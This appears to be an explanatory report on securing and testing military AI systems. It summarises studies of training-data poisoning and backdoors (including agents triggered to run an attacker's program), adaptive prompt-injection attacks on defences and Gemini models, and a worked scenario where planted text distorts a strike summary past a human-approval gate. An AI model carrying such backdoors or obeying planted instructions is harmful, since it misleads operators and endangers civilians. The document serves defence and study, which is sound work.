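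The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (essentially the model's weights). In the main comparison, larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They repeated each set-up three times and trained 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

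The team measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a noticeable breakdown. Using 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training, when they taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

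Gibberish is easy to measure but of limited military use, since an officer who receives random syllables knows that something is wrong. An enemy would gain far more from a backdoor that made the model leave out reports of civilians near a bridge, but the study did not test anything that subtle. It also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first round of training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

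### What later studies found

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined how poisoned text might reach a model through comments on public web pages. They simulated the comments and ran the pages through the usual steps of extracting and filtering training text. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages, and the team estimated that an attempt to plant text on a random page had a 0.13% chance of getting it into the final data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting.

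Graf and colleagues also planted a preference between rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. Such a preference is closer than gibberish to the slanted judgement an enemy might want. The trained models showed the preference, but assistant training removed more of it from the larger ones. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

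*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports more worrying results for agents. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The poisoning was meant to make the agents download and run the attacker's program when a trigger appeared.

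One trigger was a company's name in a folder path, which could occur naturally in a user's request. The largest model issued the harmful command on 92.7% of test prompts with this trigger, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker has to plant. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

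In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. The attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish study, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So 250 documents aren't enough for every kind of backdoor. One that causes a harmful action and survives later training seems to need many more, at least in models this small.

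The two studies found opposite effects of model size. The folder-path backdoor was stronger in larger models, rising from 13.1% in the smallest to 92.7% in the largest, whereas the planted preference faded more in larger models. The teams planted different behaviours and measured them differently. Hu and colleagues note that the leading commercial models are orders of magnitude larger than theirs, and nobody has shown which trend holds at that size.

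### Filters and training lower the success rate

Developers can filter incoming text for signs of an attack. They can also use adversarial training, as for image models, with examples that contain planted instructions. Both defences reduce the number of successful attacks, but neither guarantees protection, and their measured effectiveness depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the rate rose above 90% for most of them when the attacks were adapted to each defence. Two of the defences rely on wording alone: one marks the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after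 the untrusted text. A competition with more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against the first and 178 against the second.

Models have since become more resistant. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks written by human testers succeed less than 1% of the time against recent versions of Google's Gemini. The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker, a swarm of 16 agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The swarm tried to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's task.

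| Target | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defences by wording (Nasr and colleagues) | Fixed set of attacks | As low as 1% |
| Defences by wording (Nasr and colleagues) | Adapted to the defence | Above 95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Kurakin and colleagues) | Adaptive, 150 attempts | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Kurakin and colleagues) | Adaptive, 320 attempts | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Kurakin and colleagues) | Adaptive, 320 attempts | 90% |
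| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each (Kurakin and colleagues) | Adaptive, 320 attempts | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences on (Kurakin and colleagues) | Adaptive, 25 attempts | 7.5% |

The tests used different scenarios, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Google's defences outside the Gemini models were off in the rows with 150 or 320 attempts. The last row suggests that such extra layers help, though the attacker in that test had far fewer attempts.

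An enemy attacking a headquarters would usually be worse placed than the swarm of attacking agents in the test, because it couldn't watch the model's responses and might get only one try, but it could practise on the public version of the same commercial model. The attacker's own model also matters. Gemini 4 Argon resisted all attacks by weaker Gemini models within 150 attempts, but only 87% of attacks by agents that also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all open-weight models that anyone can download, were among the least resistant in the test. Their low resistance is a problem for armies that want to run a model on their own closed networks.

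### Defences that limit what planted text can do

Another approach is to assume some attacks will get through and limit what the planted text can influence. In one design, a planning model receives only the officer's request and writes a fixed list of tool calls. A separate model reads the untrusted reports but has no tools. It can only return values, such as a place or a time, which ordinary code inserts into the plan. CaMeL and FIDES, both listed by Kurakin and colleagues, are published defences of this kind.

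If the code is correct, this separation guarantees that planted text can't add a tool call to the plan, but the returned values may still be false. When the officer has asked for a summary, the reading model still writes it from the untrusted reports, so the summary can be as distorted as before. A fixed plan also suits intelligence work poorly, because an analyst's next question often depends on the last answer. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* argues more broadly that agents on long tasks must deal repeatedly with many parties and data sources, which doesn't fit a strict division between instructions and data.

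Least privilege means giving each agent only the data and tools that its task requires. A summarising agent without access to email can't send a secret document to anyone, whatever a planted message tells it to do. This restriction works however the attacker corrupted the model, so it also limits the damage from backdoors. Hu and colleagues recommend it for that reason, along with human confirmation of risky operations. A series of permitted steps can still add up to an attack. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which are each routine but together amount to ransomware.

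Source labels attach each claim in a summary to the document it came from. In the bridge example, they would show the officer that the sentence about military traffic is based on a single day-old message. The labels are more reliable if ordinary software attaches them, because a model can write a wrong label. Even a correct label only identifies the document, which may be false. Labels also can't reveal the patrol's report, because the paragraph contains no claim from it.

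A human-approval gate is ordinary code between an agent and a tool. It holds the agent's request until an authorised person approves it. If the agent has no other route to the tool, it cannot use the tool without approval.

### A published architecture with a human-approval gate

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these defences in a design for the Brazilian armed forces. A coordinating agent divides an officer's request into tasks for specialised agents, each with access to only part of the data and tools. Permissions depend on the type of work. An administrative agent may collect logistics and finance data and write reports, while a tactical agent may see live sensor data but can only issue alerts and suggestions.

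Braga and colleagues propose a design in which every instruction to an agent must come from an authenticated source in the chain of command, and recommendations come with their supporting evidence. A human must approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems. They have not yet built or tested a prototype.

In the bridge example, an image agent would assess the drone film, an intercept agent the radio message, and a reports agent the written material, including the planted message. The gate would affect each of the following attacks differently.

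- **The planted text makes the reports agent request a strike.** The agent should have no tool for this. If it does, the gate holds the request, and the officer can reject a strike that nobody on the staff proposed. The gate also holds a request that comes from a backdoor in the model.
- **The planted text makes an agent leak information.** The agent might include details of the bridge in a search on an outside service. This doesn't affect a weapon or operational system, so it may never reach the gate, and the limits on the agent's tools have to prevent it.
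- **The planted text makes a real launcher look harmless.** The agents recommend nothing, so the officer has nothing to approve or reject.
- **The planted text distorts the summary.** The coordinating agent leaves out the patrol's report and recommends a strike on the crane lorry. The request looks normal and cites real documents. The gate passes it as soon as the officer approves.

The distorted summary gets through because the gate checks only that a person approved it. If the officer sees only the summary and the cropped image, all the evidence they have points to a launcher. Authentication doesn't help much either, because the message did come from its stated source. Attackers can also target the messages that agents send one another. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which such attacks, including impersonation of other agents, succeeded up to 100% of the time where adequate safeguards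 were missing.

A better gate would show the officer material that the model hasn't rewritten, such as the original message, its age and a list of documents that the search found but the paragraph doesn't use. The patrol's report would appear on that list, provided the planted text had not also changed the search. The software could also regenerate the summary several times, leaving out a different source each time. If the supposed crossing disappears from the summary when the day-old message is left out, the officer can see how much of the case depends on that message. These checks would slow down the Agent Network, whose main promised benefit is speed.

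Braga and colleagues propose testing a future prototype in a simulated exercise that would measure how often injection attacks succeed, how often people override a recommendation and how long approval takes. To include the attack on the bridge summary, the exercise would have to count a strike approved on the basis of a planted report as a successful attack, even if every agent stayed within its permissions.

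## Securing the networks, suppliers and devices around the model

A planted report can mislead the officer at the bridge even when the system works as designed. An intruder who controls part of the equipment around the model can mislead the officer in other ways, without a printed patch or an injected instruction.

If the enemy alters the drone's position data on its way to headquarters, the classifier can label the vehicle correctly and the cropped image can be genuine, but the coordinates beside it could be those of a farmhouse 400 metres away. With an analyst's stolen account, the enemy could file a false message under a trusted name or delete the patrol's report. With an administrator's account on the cloud servers, the enemy might be able to replace the classifier with an altered copy, and a corrupted software update could deliver an altered copy to every unit at once. A tablet captured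 in the field might contain the model's weights, recent map data and the keys that let it join the network.

### The Army's memo on its new command system

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's replacement for older systems that handled artillery, logistics and airspace separately. It connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and runs AI applications on the shared data. Anduril, a maker of drones and battlefield software, won a $100 million contract for the prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. The company said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

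On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, signed a memo on its security. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, gives the main findings:

- Access control. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or task. One stolen account would have exposed the whole system.
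- User logging. The system kept no record of what users did, so the Army could neither notice misuse at the time nor trace it later. (Such logs also serve as evidence about how someone reached a decision.)
- Unverified software. The platform hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities still awaiting assessment, a count that says little about how many were dangerous.

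In the memo, Chiulli concluded that an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk". Chiulli also blamed a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, a statement that does not cover the other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, presented the memo as part of a process that worked. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, quotes him as saying that streamlined procedures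 had helped the Army "put mitigations in place". *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a machine-written summary from Particle.news, reports that Garciga conceded that one application still needed work.

The memo and the replies can both be accurate, since they describe different dates. But the assurances come from the people who built or oversaw the system, and a mitigation may reduce a risk without removing the flaw. The memo describes weaknesses, and none of these reports describes a break-in.

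By the summer of 2026 the NGC2 platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that each application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, and that the Army had excluded vendors who couldn't meet its requirements. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically isolated that application while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

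The Army declared NGC2 ready to scale on 29 July 2026, although one of the generals testing it called it "functional but not optimized" (DVIDS, *Army leaders*). In October, Anduril received a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the system to more units, starting with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

### The Cloud One breach

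Cloud One is the US Air Force's main cloud platform. It runs scores of applications on servers from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. On 27 November 2026, Stone and Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that hackers had broken into it (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*). Staff discovered the intrusion within the previous month or so, while upgrading the system, according to Global News' version of the story (*U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*). One anonymous source said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane.

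Administrators use a cloud's control plane to start and stop servers, attach storage, set network rules and grant permissions. An intruder inside a single application normally sees only that application's data, but one in the control plane may be able to copy another application's storage, open a new account on it or replace the program it runs, using commands that look like routine administration.

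The hosted applications include Cloud-Based Command and Control, which collects air-defence radar and other feeds from across North America, and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations. If an intruder removed a radar feed, commanders would see empty sky, and if the intruder marked a weapon as out of stock, software that ranks weapons from those records would stop proposing it. No report indicates that the hackers did either.

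Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got, which flaw they used or whether they stole anything. Its source also didn't know whether they had used their access. The Air Force declined to discuss the matter.

The most reassuring account comes from one anonymous person cited in Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). This person said the intrusion happened in early 2026, called it a minor nuisance and said it had not affected any classified or mission-critical system. The person also said that the Pentagon had since mitigated the threat, though the investigation continued.

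Reuters' sources described a more serious disruption. The Air Force paused the transfer of office applications to Cloud One, some administrators lost their rights, and investigators called in Cyber Command, the US military's cyber force. Staff also couldn't update applications already on the platform, just as the technology industry disclosed a new batch of serious flaws. A cautious response could cause all this even if the hackers had touched very little. But they apparently had access for months before anyone noticed, and investigators can rule out damage only for the period their records cover.

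In *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (Minadeo, 2026), Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, says the service should detect such intrusions within minutes. He resigned in 2021 and has criticised the platform's security since, so his view is more useful on what is technically possible than on what happened in this case. It is also unclear which contractor was in charge at the time. Reuters reports that Leidos took over from SAIC in 2025, but a Leidos spokesperson gave Minadeo a date in May, apparently May 2026, which would be after the intrusion.

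### Protecting accounts, networks and models

On many older networks, a user logs in once and the machines inside then largely trust one another. Under zero trust, software checks who is making each request, from which device, and whether that person's clearance and task justify access to the item. The analyst in the bridge example could open the drone film but not the file that names the local source, and someone who stole the analyst's account would face the same limits. The NGC2 prototype lacked this protection. Arrington, testifying to a House committee for the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, described a requirement that all of its systems connect by the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 to an identity provider, a service that confirms who users are.

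Soldiers will look for ways around security checks that are too cumbersome. An early version of the NGC2 tablet software made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the vendors for a single login with further checks in the background, Axios reported.

Armed forces also separate their networks by classification. Gateways inspect whatever passes between an unclassified network and a secret one, and some links carry data only from the unclassified network to the secret one. An intruder on the internet then has no direct route to the secret network, and a malicious program inside it has no easy way to send files out. But decision-support systems on the secret network still need commercial satellite images, foreign news and messages from local sources, all of which come from less secure networks, and making a link one-way does not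 stop poisoned documents from coming in with them.

Digital signatures can protect a model on its way to the unit that uses it. The developer's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the model file that changes if even one weight changes, and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the model, a tablet computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. If they don't match, the tablet doesn't load the file. This stops an altered copy unless an intruder can also switch off the check. As with a signed dataset, the signature doesn't protect against corruption that happened before signing. An old version with a known flaw also still has a valid signature, so somebody has to maintain a list of the versions that devices may run.

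Signing the weights doesn't keep them secret, and an enemy who had them could tailor patches and planted messages to the exact models in use. On a server, administrators can encrypt the file, restrict the accounts that may read it and watch for unusually large transfers. A field device is harder to protect because it has to decrypt the weights to run the model. If a device is captured, staff can cancel its keys to keep it off the network, but they can't get the model back and have to assume that the enemy can study it.

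Vetting suppliers starts with knowing what they have supplied. A software bill of materials lists all the components in a program, including those its suppliers took from others. When researchers find a flaw in a common component, the list shows which applications contain it. The list won't show whether someone has put poisoned images into a training set. The US Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) therefore also recommends documenting where data came from and how reliable it is. It holds suppliers to the same security standards as the organisation that uses the system. Taylar Rajic of CSIS told Minadeo it was unclear how the Pentagon vets its vendors in practice.

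Some attacks will get past all of these defences, so continuous monitoring is necessary. Monitoring tools compare current behaviour with what is normal, such as which accounts export data and which servers an application contacts. In the NGC2 test, automatic quarantine helped by acting before investigators had an answer. But if odd behaviour is enough to shut an application down, an enemy may be able to disable a critical application during a battle just by making it behave oddly.

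### Working without the AI

A staff that disconnects a suspect system needs another way to direct the battle. During the NGC2 exercise in the California desert, some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use the tablets. Those maps seem to have been improvised, but they illustrate what a rehearsed fallback needs. Someone has to keep the map current while the screens still work, so that the staff doesn't have to start with an empty one when they fail.

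A fallback plan also has to specify who may disconnect the software and on what evidence, how staff will send reports by voice radio, and which work they will drop. The last choice is the hardest, because a targeting cell of some 20 people, like the one in Probasco's exercises, can examine far fewer proposals without its software. The cell can handle fewer targets or check each one less carefully, and a commander who hasn't planned to handle fewer will be under pressure to accept less careful checks.

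Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, urged the Air Force through Minadeo to concentrate on resilience and quick recovery, but noted that people can't recover from an attack they haven't noticed. In the bridge example, the system keeps running with shifted coordinates, so a plan for outages would not be activated. A rehearsal for this danger would feed false positions into a working system and test whether anyone compares them with a second source. Staff also need a trusted copy of the software to reinstall, and time to check the data the system took in while the intruder was inside.

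### Authorization to operate

No Pentagon system may enter service until an official accepts its remaining security risk, a decision called authorization to operate. The system's owners first judge how much harm a leak, an unauthorized change or an outage would do. They choose security controls to match, put them in place, and have assessors test them. The authorizing official then reads the results and approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses. Chiulli held this role for the NGC2 prototype, so the memo came from the approval process.

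Under DoD's guide, the infrastructure that hosts an AI model needs full authorization, while the model gets a shorter security assessment whose results go into the infrastructure's file. If scans find high or critical flaws that the team can't fix before deployment, the official can refuse authorization or justify going ahead in a written plan that sets out the risks. Authorization therefore shows that the official accepted the risk, which may still be large.

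Applications can also inherit controls from the platform they run on. If the platform encrypts stored data, the owner of an application doesn't have to prove it again. Cloud One offered its users such inheritable controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFLCMC’s Cloud One Boosts DAF Cloud Migration Efforts* (2024). Inheriting controls saves a lot of repeated work, but a break-in at the control plane can undermine part of the evidence behind many approvals at once, even though the applications haven't changed.

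One-off approval suits models poorly because they often change after testing. A unit might retrain its classifier every few weeks as the enemy changes its camouflage, and a supplier might replace a language model several times a year. After each change, the test results on file describe a model no longer in use. The usual security scans offer limited help because they look for known software flaws, and a retrained classifier with a backdoor may run the same code as before with different weights.

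If every update needs full approval, units will run old models and unpatched software while they wait, but if updates need no approval, the original one soon means very little. The Pentagon is trying to avoid both problems with continuous authorization to operate. The authorizing official approves the team, its monitoring and the automated pipeline that builds and tests the software, and updates that pass the pipeline's tests can then go into use without a new signature. A 2022 Pentagon memo requires continuous monitoring of the controls, an ability to defend the system actively, and an approved method of secure development. Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (April 2026) called continuous authorization a long-held goal that few agencies had put into wide use. Garciga expected an Army-wide policy to be fully approved soon.

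### What the rules require and what is only advice

DoD's guide, whose second version dates from July 2025, is mostly advice. It lists threats to AI systems and controls against them, and lets system owners choose which controls are appropriate and feasible. It doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though organisations should use it in their annual reviews. The binding requirement to have every system assessed and authorised comes from older Pentagon instructions.

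A newer instruction has made the guide's requirements compulsory for AI tools that write software. Since 8 September 2026, teams developing proprietary software for the Pentagon may use only AI tools that were built to those requirements and have formal security approval. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that teams must treat AI-written code as unverified and record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. The instruction therefore covers AI that writes the code of a targeting application, but doesn't directly govern the model that proposes a target. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that it also requires bills of materials for custom software and checks on outside components for risks, including foreign influence.

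In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US civilian cyber agency CISA issued purely advisory guidance on AI data security with partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. They recommend tracking where data come from, signing each trusted revision, encrypting the data and limiting access. They also warn that gradual changes in incoming data can make a model less accurate, even without an attacker.

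Congress has gone further. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, binds the Pentagon in several ways:

- Section 1512 orders a security policy for all the AI that the department uses. The policy must cover data poisoning, jailbreaks, counterfeit parts and unauthorized access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a machine-written summary, gives a deadline of 180 days, which fell in mid-June 2026, and 31 August 2026 for a report to follow.
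- Section 1513 orders a security framework for the AI that the department buys, with requirements that weigh costs against benefits, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) summarises it. Contractors must comply once the Pentagon has written the framework into its procurement rules and its certification scheme for suppliers, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains.
- Another provision calls for a department-wide framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, with standards for performance, testing and security (WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) has the details).

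A bill for fiscal 2027 could add to this list. A subcommittee text published by the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and another for deploying AI models rapidly. The text is a proposal and has no legal force.

Europe has no close counterpart to these sections. NATO's AI strategy commits its members to test the safety, security and robustness of military AI throughout its life, but the commitment is political and sets no specific controls. The European Union's AI Act imposes a legal duty to protect high-risk systems against data poisoning and inputs designed to fool them, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

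### The case for and against faster approval

AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, notes that the same act that orders new AI security rules also requires the services' chief information officers to set up an "expedited review process" for products submitted for authorization. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy promised rapid use of commercial models and the removal of "bureaucratic barriers", according to Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

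Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, made the military case for speed in July 2026, saying that the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough" because the side that senses, decides and strikes first wins. Slow approval also weakens security because it leaves known flaws open. The block on updates at Cloud One created that danger. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested NGC2, told Axios that building the whole system first and taking it apart for security scans afterwards "would take forever". Scanning each application as it arrives finds flaws while they are still easy to fix.

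The case against this approach rests largely on the NGC2 memo. The prototype reached a battlefield test within weeks and still had no user logs months after the contract award. Garciga answers that the process caught the faults early, at the prototype stage, which is a fair point if the fixes hold. But it did so because an official with the power to refuse looked at the whole system. An automated pipeline runs only the tests written for it. It also becomes a target, since whoever controls it can send an approved update to every unit. The September 2026 instruction therefore treats such pipelines as critical infrastructure that needs its own authorization.

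Continuous authorization depends on continuous monitoring, so a system without user logs could not have qualified for it. Where the monitoring works, the case for speed is stronger for a software patch than for a retrained classifier. Testers can check that a patch has fixed a known flaw and that everything else still runs, but no test would reveal every backdoor in a retrained classifier or every kind of vehicle it now gets wrong. An army could send the patch through the pipeline on the same day and hold back the classifier until people have tested it.

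## How reliability is specified and tested

An army that holds back a retrained classifier for testing has to decide what the test must show. A usable reliability claim states a level of performance, the conditions in which the model reaches it, and the use for which that level is good enough. A supplier's statement that the model is "95% accurate" doesn't help much, because it leaves out the objects and conditions behind the figure and what the staff will do with the output.

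For the bridge classifier, the claim might be that in daylight drone video of snow-free farmland, filmed from below 1,500 metres, the model finds at least 90% of rocket launchers and at least 80% of its launcher alerts are correct. Those figures are high enough for alerts that prompt an analyst to take a look, but far too low for software that proposes strikes. They may not hold in other conditions, such as a forest in January.

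### Precision, recall and calibration

Recall is the share of real targets that a model finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Staff can trade one for the other by changing the score at which the software reports a target. If it reports every vehicle with a launcher score above 0.3 instead of 0.8, it misses fewer launchers but wrongly flags more lorries. A unit that expects rocket fire may want high recall. An officer choosing what to attack needs high precision, since a false alarm could lead to an attack on a civilian lorry.

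A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, of every 100 vehicles it identifies as launchers with a score of 0.88, about 88 should be launchers. Testers can check this by grouping past outputs with similar scores and counting how many in each group were correct.

Even a well-calibrated score becomes misleading when the mix of vehicles changes. Suppose testers calibrated the bridge classifier on pictures in which half the vehicles were launchers. A score of 0.88 means odds of about 7 to 1 that the vehicle is a launcher. In a district where only one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the odds before anyone looks at the picture are 1 to 99 instead of even. The same picture raises them to about 7 to 99, or a probability of about 7%.

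### Why most alerts can be wrong

The rarity of targets affects precision just as strongly. Imagine a drone that films 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military targets, and a detector that is right 95% of the time on targets and on everything else. It flags 95 of the 100 targets. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 other objects, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 alerts are correct, or about 16%. As a formula:

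precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here r is the recall, f is the share of non-targets that the detector flags, and b is the base rate, the share of all objects that are targets. If half the objects were targets, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. Testers often find it convenient to use equal numbers of launchers and lorries, but a model that does well on such a test can still produce mostly false alarms in the field.

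A second sensor can help a great deal. Suppose a radar is also right 95% of the time on both kinds of object, and the software raises an alert only when the camera and radar agree. How much the radar helps depends on whether the two sensors make their mistakes independently.

| Set-up | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 95 | 495 | 16% |
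| Camera and radar, independent errors | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Camera and radar, radar repeats half of the camera's false alarms | 90 | 248 | 27% |

If the two sensors' errors are independent, the radar removes 95% of the camera's false alarms but causes about five more targets to be missed. Most of that benefit disappears if the radar repeats half of the camera's false alarms. This could easily happen, because a crane lorry may resemble a launcher in both a photograph and a radar image, and both models may have been trained on the same mislabelled database. If the radar repeated all the camera's errors, precision would stay at 16%, but the officer would see two sources that agree. Testers therefore have to measure how often the sensors err on the same objects, because multiplying the two error rates together assumes that the errors are independent.

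### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a supplier claims that its model makes fewer than one error in 1,000 decisions. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, that chance falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. About 3,000 trials without an error therefore support the claim with 95% confidence, because a model with an error rate of one in 1,000 or worse would pass such a test less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the claimed error rate gives the approximate number of error-free trials needed, so a claim of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000. If the test allows one error, the claim of one in 1,000 needs about 4,700 trials.

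This calculation treats each trial as a separate, random draw from the conditions in which the army will use the model. A minute of video contains about 1,800 frames, but if they all show the same lorry from the same angle, they count as little more than one trial. Rare targets make sampling harder. To support a claim that the model misses fewer than one launcher in 1,000, all 3,000 trials must involve launchers. Where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a random sample would have to include about 300,000 vehicles. Testers can film their own launchers on a training ground instead, but then they choose the weather, the background and the camouflage, so the trials are no longer random draws.

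Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in testing and those in use, weakens the claim even if the sample was large. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined the problem for the Air Force. Their *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes a model that has no training data from below-freezing weather and so will be inaccurate in the cold. The shift can also be gradual, as when a landscape changes or dirt builds up on a sensor, and an update to the sensor's software can cause it too. Models can't reliably detect that an input is unlike their training data, so the bridge classifier might give a snow-covered tractor a launcher score of 0.88 with no warning that the score is unreliable.

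A unit that retrains its classifier every month would need 3,000 new trials a month to keep making the same reliability claim. Rerunning the old test pictures shows whether the new version has lost an ability the old one had. But if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes, those pictures have in effect become training data.

An enemy can also choose which cases the classifier faces. Once it finds an arrangement of nets that hides a launcher from the classifier, it can use that arrangement on every launcher, and a failure that occurred once in 1,000 trials may then occur almost every time. The National Academies therefore want testers to work closely with the red teams that look for such weaknesses. Because nobody can test for every possible backdoor trigger, they also suggest monitors that track a model's performance in use. Testers would make the model fail on purpose and check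 that the monitor raises an alarm.

### Maven away from the desert

Maven has operated through several changes of terrain and weather, but the public evidence is limited and mostly old. A week after its first combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

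Analysts in Somalia had a worse experience and soon stopped using the early algorithms. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson explains that the algorithms judged each video frame separately, so their detections flickered on and off. If the 80% counted single frames, the software would have lost each object several times a second. The algorithms also picked up everything in view. The Maven team sent someone who understood the work to sit with the analysts and adjust the display. The software eventually spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, but Manson says it was still "extremely shonky for years after that".

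In other tests, Maven reportedly identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training data came largely from deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that in Ukraine the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and of more than 1,500 algorithms, only about two dozen were good enough for use in Ukraine. A later project used Maven algorithms to recognise Chinese ships from small unmanned boats. Manson told Hendrix that spray on the lens could make the algorithms lose track of a vessel.

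These accounts make it plausible that changed conditions cause large losses in performance, but they don't give precision or recall under defined conditions. They also describe software that the Pentagon has since improved. CSIS reports that performance is dramatically better "by all accounts" than in 2024, but it quantifies only the gains in speed. It cites an anonymous official who credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase.

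Small error rates matter more when a system works quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency produced Maven's vision models, said in March 2026 that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 99% of them were correct, ten an hour would be wrong. The article also attributes to CSIS an estimate of 25% for "error propagation" in AI-assisted targeting under variable conditions. That figure can't be used to measure reliability without knowing which system and conditions it covers and how error was defined.

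### Language models as staff planners

A military plan, unlike a vehicle label, has no single correct version to test against. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) therefore breaks good staff work into many small requirements. The team, mostly from the AI company Scale AI, tested mission analysis, the early planning step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 requirements that a model's brief could pass or fail. In one crisis, US forces protect Cuban civilians while their headquarters plans for a regime change that nobody has yet approved. A good brief states that the two must stay separate.

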